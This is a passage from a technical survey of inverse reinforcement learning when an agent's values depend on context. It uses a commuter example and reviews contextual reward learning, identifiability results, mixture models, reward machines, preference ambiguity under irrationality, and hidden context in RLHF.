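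where $\phi_i$ might be the distance from the stove and $\phi_i'$ is a learned version of it that goes flat when the stove is off. The method learns which parts of the state act as context, so nobody has to label them. It learns from people's comparisons of pairs of states, not from demonstrations.

It needed a tenth as many preference queries from simulated users as a method that learned many tasks together without separating preferences from context. The simulated users' rewards had exactly the form it assumes, which gave it an advantage. A study with 12 people found that they could teach the robot their own contextual preferences, and that these differed. Fixing $\theta$ assumes that a person's values stay the same across contexts, which would be wrong for someone who cares less about safety when in a hurry.

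### Doctors treating sepsis

Belogolovsky and colleagues applied their contextual method to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using intensive-care records. They first tested it in a simulator built from the records, where they chose the true map from context to reward. In the simulator, the method needed far fewer examples to generalise to new patients than behavioural cloning, which learns to predict actions directly. The researchers explain that a small change in a patient's context changes the reward only slightly but can change the best treatment abruptly, so rewards are easier to interpolate than actions. The learned policies earned nearly the full reward, even though they often chose different actions from the expert.

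The test on real doctors used 14,591 patient trajectories, each covering more than 40 hours in four-hour steps. Of these, 60% were for training, 20% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for the final test. The context was seven facts about the patient: sex, age, weight, a coma score, a score for other illnesses, whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start, and whether this was a readmission. The action was one of five dose ranges for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers grouped measurements of blood pressure, shock and fluids into 5,000 states and estimated separate transition probabilities for five clusters of patients.

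| Model | Held-out doses predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Contextual reward, neural network | 83.7% ± 1.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 73.1% ± 0.8 |
| Contextual reward, linear | 45.2% ± 7.1 |

The linear map did so badly that its form is probably wrong for these patients. One likely reason is that age, weight and illness interact, though the large variation between runs suggests that the fitting was also unstable.

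Doctors very plausibly adapt treatment to the patient's context, as Belogolovsky and colleagues infer from the network's success, but the experiment doesn't test this because all three models received the context. The network's ten-point lead over behavioural cloning may come from modelling a reward, or from using the estimated transition probabilities for planning. Belogolovsky and colleagues also compare their result with two earlier methods that scored about 80% on similar data, but those methods differ in other ways. A simple check would be to shuffle the seven facts among patients and refit the network. If accuracy stayed near 84%, the context would be contributing little to the network's predictions.

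The true rewards are unknown, as they were for the mice, so accuracy is the only available check. In the simulator, accuracy was an imperfect guide to value.

### When the context is an instruction

A person can also describe the context in words. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) trained one reward function $r(s\mid\ell)$ for a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, where $\ell$ is now an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The state has 19 numbers, most of them irrelevant to any given instruction. With few demonstrations, a network that simply receives the instruction as an input can learn accidental patterns, such as where the table happened to be.

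To prevent this, they ask a language model which of the 19 numbers matter for the instruction. The answer is a mask $m$, with $m_j=1$ for a relevant number and 0 for an irrelevant one. During training they add random noise to one number at a time and penalise any change in the reward when that number is irrelevant:

$$\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\,\big|.$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state with noise in its $j$-th entry. In simulation, plain conditioning on the instruction needed 4.7 times as much data on average to perform equally well. On a real arm, with 1,200 human demonstrations of 50 preferences, the mask cut the loss from acting on the learned reward by 45%. A mask based on the true preference cut it by 59%, so the language model's mistakes made the mask less effective.

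When an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", the system gives the language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks what explains the detour. The model's answers included the right clarification 76% of the time.

*GRACE* (2025) has a language model write the reward as a program, then improves the program by evolutionary search. In a set of simple grid tasks, it found a single program that takes both the state and a goal stated in words as inputs, after fewer than 100 rounds of search. A person can read such a program and see how the reward depends on the goal, which is hard to do with a neural network.

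These methods get much of their information from the wording of the instructions. "Stay away from the laptop" is almost a description of the reward, whereas "20 minutes late" is a fact about the world, and the analyst still has to learn how it affects the commuter's values. Success with instructions is therefore weak evidence that a method could learn how values depend on circumstances.

### Inferring the context from one demonstration

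Meta-learning methods train on many related tasks so that they can learn a new one from very little data. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, use unlabelled demonstrations of many tasks to train three networks together. One reads a trajectory $\tau$ and estimates a context variable $m$, one computes a reward $f(s,a,m)$, and one chooses actions given $m$. Nothing so far would stop the reward network from ignoring $m$. They therefore add a term that rewards the system when the first network can recover $m$ from the behaviour that the reward produces:

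$$\mathbb E_{m,\tau}\big[\log q(m\mid\tau)\big].$$

InfoGAIL's bonus for recognisable intentions is similar, so tasks that share many actions may cause trouble here too.

At test time, the system sees one demonstration of a new task and infers $m$. In an unchanged environment, the resulting policy did about as well as methods that only imitate. The researchers then changed the environment after the demonstration, by moving a barrier in a maze or disabling two of a simulated ant's legs, and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. Higher average returns are better:

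| | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.4 | 331 |
| Reward with inferred context | −9.0 | 153 |
| One reward for all tasks | −29.1 | −76 |
| Imitation with inferred context | −28.6 | −28 |

Copying the demonstrated path no longer works here, so the learner must infer the goal to succeed. The single reward failed because it averaged over tasks with different goals.

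Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn starting parameters $\theta$ instead of using a context variable. A few steps of ordinary IRL from $\theta$ should lead to a good reward for any task in the family. For each training task, they take a gradient step using some of its demonstrations, $\phi=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$, and then adjust $\theta$ so that $\phi$ explains the task's other demonstrations.

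Tests in simulated houses used five demonstrations per new task. For tasks that required carrying an object to another place, the method's learned reward led to success 52% of the time, compared with 42% for IRL from scratch. Starting from parameters that fitted all the training tasks on average did worse than starting from scratch, with 37% success. For plain navigation, the success rates were 91%, 88% and 84%, in the same order. In a simpler two-dimensional world, IRL from scratch caught up once it had about 20 demonstrations. The method assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

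In both methods the learner infers the "context" from behaviour, so it is available only after the agent has acted. Knowing that the commuter is late wouldn't help until someone had linked lateness to particular values of $m$. In the general setting of *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the starting states and transition probabilities may also depend on the context variable, as well as the reward.

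### Fixed values under changing circumstances

Changing circumstances can also help to pin down values that don't change. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, study an expert who always minimises the same unknown costs $v$ while the options $X$ and the context function $f$ vary from one decision to the next:

$$x^*\in\arg\min_{x\in X}\; v^\top f(x).$$

Each observed choice rules out the cost vectors under which another option would have been better. If the commuter pays $4 to save ten minutes, ten minutes are worth at least $4 to them. If they refuse to pay $6 for the same saving on another day, ten minutes are worth at most $6. A minute is therefore worth between 40 and 60 cents.

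Besbes and colleagues show that the safest way to decide for the expert is to act on the central direction of the remaining cost vectors. If every remaining vector is within an angle $\alpha$ of that direction, with $\alpha$ at most 90°, the worst possible loss on a new decision is $\sin\alpha$, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In the commuter's case, with costs measured per minute and per dollar, the two choices reduce $\alpha$ from 45° to about 4.6° and the worst loss from 0.71 to 0.08.

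When decisions arrive in sequence, always acting on the centre can fail badly, because a run of awkward problems can cause losses without ruling out many cost vectors. A modified algorithm keeps the total loss over $T$ decisions to the order of $d^4\log T$, where $d$ is the number of costs. The best earlier guarantee grew with $\sqrt T$.

All this assumes that the expert never makes a mistake. Under that assumption, the method also tests whether the costs are fixed. If the commuter pays $6 to save ten minutes on a late morning but refuses to pay $4 for the same saving on an ordinary one, no single value of time fits both choices. Adding lateness to the context function makes them consistent. But if the expert can make mistakes, one careless choice would look the same as a change in values.

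### A relevant fact that nobody recorded

Suppose the analyst records the weather each morning but not whether the commuter is late. It rains on 40% of mornings. The commuter is late on 70% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones, and the weather has no other effect on the choice of road. Use of the fast road is then

$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$$

when it rains and 0.34 when it is dry. The log-odds are 0.80 and −0.66, so the fitted map adds 1.46 to the value of the fast road in the rain, though the commuter doesn't care about rain at all.

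Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a linear model of the choice probability, the error equals the missing fact's effect times how much that fact changes with the recorded one. Lateness raises use of the fast road by 0.7 and rain raises the chance of lateness by 0.5, so the error is 0.35, the gap between 0.69 and 0.34. Recording more mornings would make the analyst more certain of the wrong map. The map would also predict held-out mornings well, because the link between rain and lateness is the same there. But if the commuter moved closer to work and was late on only 20% of mornings in any weather, the map would still predict 69% use of the fast road in the rain, when the true figure would be 34%.

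Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time.

One proposed method estimates how much information might be missing. It fits one reward to all the data, freezes it, and then finds the smallest adjustment to each trajectory's reward that makes the recorded actions nearly optimal. In a simulated navigation task where a hidden fact determines whether to go left or right at a fork, ordinary IRL matched only 68% of the actions around the fork but nearly all the actions elsewhere. The average adjustment was 1.2 with one hidden yes-or-no fact and 2.7 with two. It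 was 1.1 when one hidden fact determined the correct turn at two forks, so the measure tracked the amount of missing information rather than the number of decisions that information affected.

They then applied it to intensive-care treatment of low blood pressure:

| Recorded facts given to the model | Actions matched by one reward | Matched after adjustment | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
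| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| All 14 clinical measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The useful measurements cut the adjustment by more than half, and the weak predictors hardly changed it, as expected. But even with all the recorded data, a single reward failed to predict more than a third of the doctors' actions. Benac and colleagues point out that doctors also rely on bedside impressions that the database doesn't record.

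The method fits each patient's adjustment to that patient's own treatment, so the 89% measures fit rather than prediction. The method also assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal, so it counts their real mistakes as missing information. Each adjustment changes the reward for one trajectory, so the same numbers could describe doctors who wanted different things for different patients.

A hidden fact causes a further problem when it affects both what the agent does and what happens next. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver who sees the car in front slow down, while the learner sees only the driver's actions and the distance between the cars. The slowing affects both, so the learner can misjudge how each action changes the distance. Even if the learner knows that the driver wants more distance, its policy may perform worse than the driver's.

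*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) proves that when an unobserved context affects both rewards and transitions, recorded behaviour alone doesn't determine the expected rewards needed for planning. It proposes using proxies, which are recorded variables that carry enough information about the hidden context to reconstruct those rewards. The time the commuter left home might serve as a proxy for lateness, but a good proxy for a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks would be much harder to find.

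## When can behaviour distinguish several rewards from one?

Recording more mornings reduces sampling error, but it can't settle every question about the commuter. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Even a single reward is not identifiable from one agent's behaviour in one environment. A model with several rewards has the same ambiguity in each of them, and the analyst must also determine whether the agent has several rewards at all.

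### What one reward leaves open

Suppose an analyst knows the transition probabilities and knows exactly how often a Boltzmann agent takes each action in each state. Let $v(s)$ be the total worth to the agent of being in state $s$. With $\beta=1$ and the smooth version of the equation for $Q$, the policy satisfies $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-v(s)$, and therefore

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

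The analyst knows the first term but not $v$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that every choice of $v$ gives a reward that reproduces the policy exactly, and that no other rewards do. For example, a 5-by-5 grid with four actions has 100 unknown rewards. Because the action frequencies in each cell sum to one, behaviour supplies only 75 independent numbers, which leaves 25 free, one for each cell.

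Raising $v$ by $\Phi(s)$ in each state adds $\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$ to the reward. This change, called potential shaping, generalises the bonus for entering a state and matching penalty for leaving it. If $\Phi$ is the same everywhere, shaping adds the same constant to every reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to work by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and notes that the data also don't determine the reward in situations the agent never reaches.

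If the toll rises by an amount whose worth in reward is known, all the candidate rewards predict the same response, because adding potential shaping doesn't change behaviour, whatever else is in the reward. But if the toll road starts to lead somewhere new, their predictions differ.

The scale of the reward is a separate problem, because the formula assumes that $\beta$ is known. The rarer a mistake is, the more the agent must lose by making it, and $\beta$ is needed to convert the mistake's frequency into the size of that loss. If $\beta$ is unknown, the frequencies show only how large the losses are relative to each other. If the agent never makes mistakes, there are no frequencies from which to infer the sizes of the losses. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which an optimal agent's reward can be recovered only up to a constant and a scale, even when the agent is observed in many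 well-chosen environments.

### A second environment

Watching the agent in a different environment can remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose the café is on the toll road. Let $d$ be the toll road's reward minus the free road's, excluding the café, and let $c$ be the discounted value of passing the café. The log-odds of taking the toll road are $d+c$, and they become $d-c$ if the café moves to the free road. If a commuter's log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.20 after the move, the two observations give $d=1.20$ and $c=1.00$.

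Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant if the two affect the agent differently enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this can fail. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with another potential in the second, at least two rewards fit both sets of behaviour.

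The theorem also requires the agent to have the same reward in both places, which an analyst studying changing values can't assume. Suppose the commuter doesn't care about the café, but was late throughout the weeks before it moved and on time afterwards. The log-odds go from 2.20 to −1.39. An analyst who assumes a single reward gets $d=0.41$ and $c=1.79$, and wrongly concludes that the commuter values the café.

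Two unknowns can always be chosen to fit two numbers, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from these data. A third arrangement might reveal it. If the café closes, the coffee explanation predicts that the commuter will take the toll road on 60% of mornings, but the true figure is 90% when the commuter is late and 20% otherwise. With more than two actions per state, data from two environments can be enough to contradict the assumption of a single reward, because there are more equations than unknowns. A contradiction shows that something changed between the environments, but it could be the agent's beliefs or carefulness rather than its values.

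Observing an agent under a deadline can help identify its reward, much as observing it in a second environment can. An agent with ten steps left plans differently from one with two, and if the reward is the same at every step, this difference helps to separate the immediate reward from the value of later rewards. Cao and colleagues show that $m+1$ steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant in a deterministic world where the agent can stay put at its starting state and reach every other state within $m$ moves. This result requires exact knowledge of the policy at each step and of any reward for the final state. For an agent that starts in the corner of a 5-by-5 grid, nine steps are enough.

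If the reward can change from step to step, the full ambiguity returns, because the analyst can again choose any value for each state at each time. A model of drifting goals therefore loses the information that a fixed reward would provide. Even with a fixed reward, an agent facing a deadline behaves differently as time runs out, so a change in its behaviour is not by itself evidence that its goal has changed.

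### Every reward has its own unit

With $K$ intentions, there are $K$ unknown functions $v_j$ and $K$ unknown scales $\beta_j$. Choices made under intention $j$ reveal at most the product $\beta_j r_j$, up to potential shaping. This ambiguity doesn't affect sorting demonstrations or predicting behaviour once the intention is known, but it matters for a learner like that of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which is unsure of the intention and acts on an average of the rewards.

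Constants and potentials are harmless here as long as the environment stays the same, because they change the total reward of every policy by the same amount. The scales are not. If the probability of a late morning is $q$, the averaged reward favours the toll road when

$$q\,\frac{2.20}{\beta_{\text{late}}}>(1-q)\,\frac{1.39}{\beta_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

Equal $\beta$s give the earlier threshold of 39%. If the commuter chooses twice as carefully when late, the threshold is 56%, and if half as carefully, it is 24%. Each threshold between 0 and 100% corresponds to some ratio of the two $\beta$s, and the commuter's choices are the same in every case.

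Researchers usually choose the relative scale of the rewards by convention. Setting every $\beta$ to 1 assumes that the agent is equally careful under every intention. Rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1 assumes that equally much is at stake under each, and would put the commuter's threshold at 50%. Economists have the same difficulty when they add up the utilities of different people. Here the utilities belong to one person, but their relative scale still can't be determined from choices that are each made under a single intention.

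### How many choices reveal a hidden context?

As the commuter's mornings showed earlier, one choice a day can't reveal a hidden context, but three choices on the same morning can. The exact probabilities are:

| Fast choices out of three | Two contexts (0.9 and 0.2) | One chooser at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.296 | 0.111 |
| Two | 0.155 | 0.359 |
| One | 0.241 | 0.389 |
| None | 0.308 | 0.141 |

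The three choices must share a context. If the analyst collects one choice from each of three mornings and lateness is independent from day to day, all three choices are fast with probability 0.111 under either model.

The three-choice data do more than reject the single chooser. They also fix both probabilities and the share of late mornings. Let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ be the probabilities that one, two or three given choices on the same morning are all fast. Here they are 0.48, 0.348 and 0.2964. The two unknown probabilities are the roots of some quadratic $x^2=ax+b$. Multiplying this equation by 1 or by $x$ and averaging over mornings gives

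$$m_2=a\,m_1+b,\qquad m_3=a\,m_2+b\,m_1.$$

The solution is $a=1.1$ and $b=-0.18$, and the quadratic $x^2-1.1x+0.18=0$ has roots 0.9 and 0.2. The share of late mornings must be 0.4, because only that share gives an average of 0.48.

With two choices per morning, the analyst knows $m_1$ and $m_2$ but not $m_3$, and many different commuters fit those two values. One of them is late on half of all mornings and takes the fast road with probability 0.82 when late and 0.14 otherwise. A third choice per morning would reveal the difference, because this commuter takes the fast road exactly twice in three choices on 20% of mornings instead of 15%.

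The classical condition for such mixtures is that $M$ groups, here contexts, need at least $2M-1$ repeated choices. The $2M-1$ unknowns are the $M$ choice probabilities and $M-1$ of the shares, since the shares sum to one. The number of fast choices out of $T$ can take $T+1$ values, and their frequencies also sum to one, so the data provide $T$ independent numbers. Two contexts therefore need at least three choices, and ten need at least nineteen.

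The condition assumes that the analyst already knows an upper limit on the number of contexts. Three choices can separate two contexts from one, but a model with three contexts, or with a continuous range of urgency, can match the same three-choice data perfectly. (Estimating the number from a finite sample is harder still, and a later section takes that up.)

### When earlier choices affect later ones

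The calculation also assumes that the commuter's choices are independent once the context is fixed. A commuter with no hidden context but a strong habit of repeating the last choice would also show extra agreement within a morning. The two explanations differ in how often the choices at the first and third junctions agree. In the two-context model, they agree 74% of the time, the same as the first and second. A habit that matches the agreement between neighbouring junctions gives only 61% between the first and third, because it links each choice only to the one before it.

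Economists have worked out how many observations per person are needed to separate lasting types from habits of this kind. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) shows that when all types face the same transition probabilities, three periods are enough if the analyst also records a variable that takes at least as many values as there are types and affects each type's choices differently. The toll could be such a variable, since a rise might put off a relaxed commuter more than a hurried one. If the current choice depends on the previous one, their result requires six periods.

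Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, explain where the six periods come from. The analyst keeps only the sequences with the same choice, say the slow road, in periods 1, 3 and 5. Each choice depends only on the type and the choice before it, so in these sequences the choices in periods 2, 4 and 6 are independent given the type and provide three clues to it, as the three choices on one morning do.

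But Higgins and Jochmans also find that because the argument runs separately for each value, with arbitrary type labels each time, "type 1" in one run may be "type 2" in another. Mixing up the types would be a serious error in inverse reinforcement learning, because the reward depends on the policy in all states at once. An analyst could combine the hurried commuter's behaviour on the ring road with the relaxed commuter's behaviour in town, and infer a reward that the commuter has in neither mood.

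Their own proof closes the gap and needs only four periods, or $3+p$ if choices depend on the last $p$ periods. It matches the labels by following paths from one value to another, under three conditions:

- From each value, the types' probabilities for what comes next must be different enough that no type's can be written as a weighted combination of the others'.
- For any two types and any value, there must be some route back to that value that the types take with different probabilities.
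- At least one value must have a path connecting it to every other value that all types sometimes take.

With four periods, the method can distinguish at most as many types as the record has distinct values. With six periods, the limit is the square of that number, so the method could distinguish up to four types from a record that only marks choices as fast or slow.

All these types are permanent, which suits differences between people or between whole mornings. *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables* (Hu and Shum, 2012) covers hidden states that change over time, as in the switching models. The result requires five periods, or four if the rules of change stay the same throughout. In an earlier version (Hu and Shum, 2008), the hidden state may depend on its own last value and on the last observation. SWIRL uses the same kind of dependence to let a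 mouse's location trigger a change of goal. Higgins and Jochmans point out that Hu and Shum rely on outside information to label the hidden states consistently. An example would be the assumption that a hurried commuter is always more likely than a relaxed one to take the fast road.

Recording length is therefore rarely the obstacle in animal studies. A 500-step run of a mouse in the labyrinth contains hundreds of overlapping four-step windows, all usable if the mouse follows the same rules throughout. The other conditions might still fail. If two goals produce nearly the same movements, the behaviour differs too little to tell them apart, and a model in which the next goal depends only on the last step may not capture thirst that builds up over an hour.

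More options per choice can make up for fewer choices. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, treat types either as different people or as different states of one person. They prove that three occasions can reveal both the shares and the choice probabilities of $r$ types, while two can't. For each occasion $j$, let $v_j$ be the largest number such that any $v_j$ types could all choose different options. Three occasions are sufficient if

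$$v_1+v_2+v_3\ge 2r+2.$$

With two roads, each $v_j$ is at most 2, so the sum is at most 6, which is just enough for two types. If the commuter could also take a train and might use any of the three options in any context, the sum would be 9, which is enough for three types. With only two roads, three types needed five choices.

The result holds "generically", meaning for all choice probabilities except a set so small that a random draw would almost never fall in it. But a real agent's choice probabilities can fall in that set for systematic reasons. If the commuter behaves the same way at the last of the three junctions whether late or not, the analyst learns nothing about lateness there and is back to two useful choices.

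Bruneel-Zupanc (2025), in *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models*, studies people who choose an option and an amount together, such as a road and a speed, and needs more than six observations per person to identify the permanent types. Kitamura and Laage (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures*, need only one observation per person, provided that the outcome is a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose commuters record their speed on days with different amounts of traffic. If traffic shifts each type's whole distribution of speeds without changing its shape, and shifts some types more than others, an analyst can identify the types from how the combined distribution changes shape. Kitamura and Laage show that without such a restriction, an analyst can split the combined distribution into two parts in any number of ways.

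These theorems show that each type's behaviour can be recovered. Inferring a reward from that behaviour is a separate step, and it leaves each type's reward with its own undetermined shaping potential, additive constant and scale.

### Several values, or one value with conditions?

Two rewards described the commuter's mornings exactly as well as one reward with a lateness feature. The same holds for any $K$ rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$ with an observable trigger that determines which one is active. Let $u$ be the number of the active reward, and let $\delta(u,s')$ be its next value when the agent arrives in state $s'$. Now count $u$ as part of the state, and define a single reward and new transition probabilities:

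$$\tilde r\big((s,u),a\big)=r_u(s,a),\qquad \tilde p\big((s',u')\mid(s,u),a\big)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }u'=\delta(u,s'),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Along any sequence of states and actions, the two descriptions give the agent the same reward at every step. Every policy therefore has the same value under both, and an agent that plans in the same way makes the same choices. Conversely, any reward on the larger state can be split into one reward for each value of $u$. "The commuter has two values" and "the commuter has one value that depends on lateness" are therefore the same hypothesis, and no experiment on choices can distinguish them.

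The proof assumes that the agent plans in the same way under both descriptions. In HIQL and similar switching models, the agent instead plans as if its current goal were permanent, and this changes its behaviour. Suppose a relaxed commuter knows that a meeting will make the return trip urgent. Buying a pass now lowers reward by 0.5 units but will add 2 units later. Ignoring discounting, a commuter who plans with a single reward on the larger state buys the pass with probability 0.82. A commuter who ignores the coming change of goal considers only the immediate loss and buys it with probability 0.38.

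Buying the pass shows foresight, but not that the commuter has only one value, since a person with two separate values might also plan for the one that will matter later. Economists call agents "sophisticated" if they foresee changes in their own preferences and "naive" if they don't. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies agents whose preferences between earlier and later rewards shift as time passes, and proves that the choices of a sophisticated Boltzmann agent determine its reward only up to a matching form of potential shaping. The reward therefore remains ambiguous even when the agent has foresight.

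A reward machine represents the enlarged state formally, as a small diagram of numbered nodes. The agent moves between nodes as it encounters labelled places, and its reward depends on both the current node and the label. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) presents an algorithm for recovering such a machine from behaviour without seeing the nodes. The algorithm relies mainly on the fact that if an agent acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. It finds the smallest machine consistent with all such differences, then fits the rewards by ordinary IRL.

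In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a 16-cell grid. From its behaviour after histories of up to six labels, the algorithm found six machines, all identical except for the names of their nodes. The general guarantee requires much longer histories, with a length equal to the number of states times the square of the maximum number of nodes, or 256 steps in this case. It also assumes exact knowledge of the agent's policy after each history.

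In another test, a robot had to stack blocks in two arrangements in order while avoiding a forbidden one. Success earned 1 at every later step, while the forbidden arrangement earned 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so it moved at random and its later behaviour didn't show whether it had succeeded. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted the behaviour. Only one machine with three nodes did, apart from renaming, but the true machine has four, so choosing the simplest explanation gave the wrong answer.

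### Value or mistake?

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues its reward fairly well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It models a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The analyst sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

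Their proof uses deterministic policies, but the commuter's late mornings illustrate the point just as well. Each of these pairs produces the toll road with probability 0.9:

| Planner | Reward for toll road minus free road | What it says about the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, $\beta=1$ | +2.20 | Wants to get there fast |
| Boltzmann, $\beta=-1$ | −2.20 | Wants the free road and tends to do the opposite |
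| Boltzmann, $\beta=-1.58$ | −1.39 | Wants the same as on other mornings but acts against it when late |
| Fixed rule that ignores the reward | 0 | Wants nothing |

The first section's argument against a single noisy reward assumed that $\beta$ is positive. This is an assumption about how people choose, and the observed choices don't test it.

Observing the commuter in more environments doesn't help in the way it did with the café, because the planner may have a different quirk in each one. A helper can't solve the problem by hedging either. Suppose a robot chooses the commuter's road on late mornings. If it always takes the toll road and the commuter wants the free road, its loss is the maximum possible. If it tosses a coin, it loses half the maximum whichever reward is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no policy can guarantee a smaller loss while every reward remains possible.

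Preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour isn't enough to identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Given any pair that fits the behaviour, a few more instructions can compute the policy and build a degenerate pair that also produces it. For example, the new planner can follow that policy whatever the reward, with the reward set to zero, or it can be perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. These degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the true one. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so simplicity can't be used to tell what someone wants from the exact opposite.

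The degenerate program may well use the true planner and reward to compute the behaviour. So favouring simple programs might yield one that contains the true planner and reward, but it can't determine which part of that program is the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Such a pair would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions of rationality on which people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, but all the results assume a programming language in which such relabelling takes only a short program.

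All the pairs in the table predict the same behaviour, but the ambiguity still matters for a robot that is supposed to serve the commuter. The robot has to act on a reward, and the best road depends on which pair it uses. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, accepts that this kind of ambiguity is harmless for theories in physics. If two theories always make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, and either will do for making forecasts.

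A better reply is that we infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that we can do this because we share assumptions about what counts as a sensible wish or an ordinary mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope a few of them, combined with plenty of data, will be enough.

Several methods already work this way. Some researchers assume a particular bias, such as excessive impatience, and infer its strength together with the preferences. A 2019 paper that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Other researchers try to explain biases as the best use of limited thinking time, which would make many apparent mistakes sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely difficult in practice and assumes that human goals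 are roughly the same as evolution's.

Evidence other than behaviour, such as the dopamine recordings from freely moving mice, could also help, because the theorem concerns only what an observer can learn from the policy. But to use the recordings, an analyst must assume that dopamine tracks reward, which is another assumption about how the animal works.

The argument applies to how an analyst describes a context shift. A reversal of preference will be described as a change in values if the analyst assumes that the planner stays the same across contexts, or as a mistake, a change in beliefs or a missing feature of the situation if the analyst assumes that values stay the same. Both descriptions can fit the same choices equally well. When Dietrich and List call William weak-willed for forgetting his politeness near chocolate, they add the judgement that the politeness, not the greed, is really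 his.

More choices can inform that judgement. If the commuter, on a calm evening, loads money onto a toll account for the next morning they are running late, that suggests they stand by their hurried choices. If they delete the toll app instead, they seem to regard those choices as mistakes. Either action shows what the commuter, when calm, thinks of the hurried choices, but the analyst still has to decide whether that calm view should take precedence.

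## What do pairwise preferences reveal when people judge in different contexts?

An analyst could ask the commuter which of two routes they prefer instead of watching them drive. Developers of language models collect judgements of this kind on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score answers from their choices, and the developers train the language model to give answers that score highly. The judges differ in how much time they have and how well they know the subject, and they may have received different instructions. The reward model's input usually includes none of this information.

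### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$:

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann policy with two actions and $\beta=1$. If 75% of judges prefer the first answer, its reward is higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.10. The reward $r$ is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

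Comparisons are easier to interpret than driving in one respect, which is that potential shaping doesn't arise, because the judge compares finished answers and has no future to plan for. If a single reward produced all the choices, enough comparisons would determine it up to a constant for each prompt, with the scale fixed by setting $\beta=1$.

### A hidden context turns fitting into voting

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what the fitted score means when several rewards produced the choices. It uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the judge's identity, the day of the week or the criterion the judge was told to apply.

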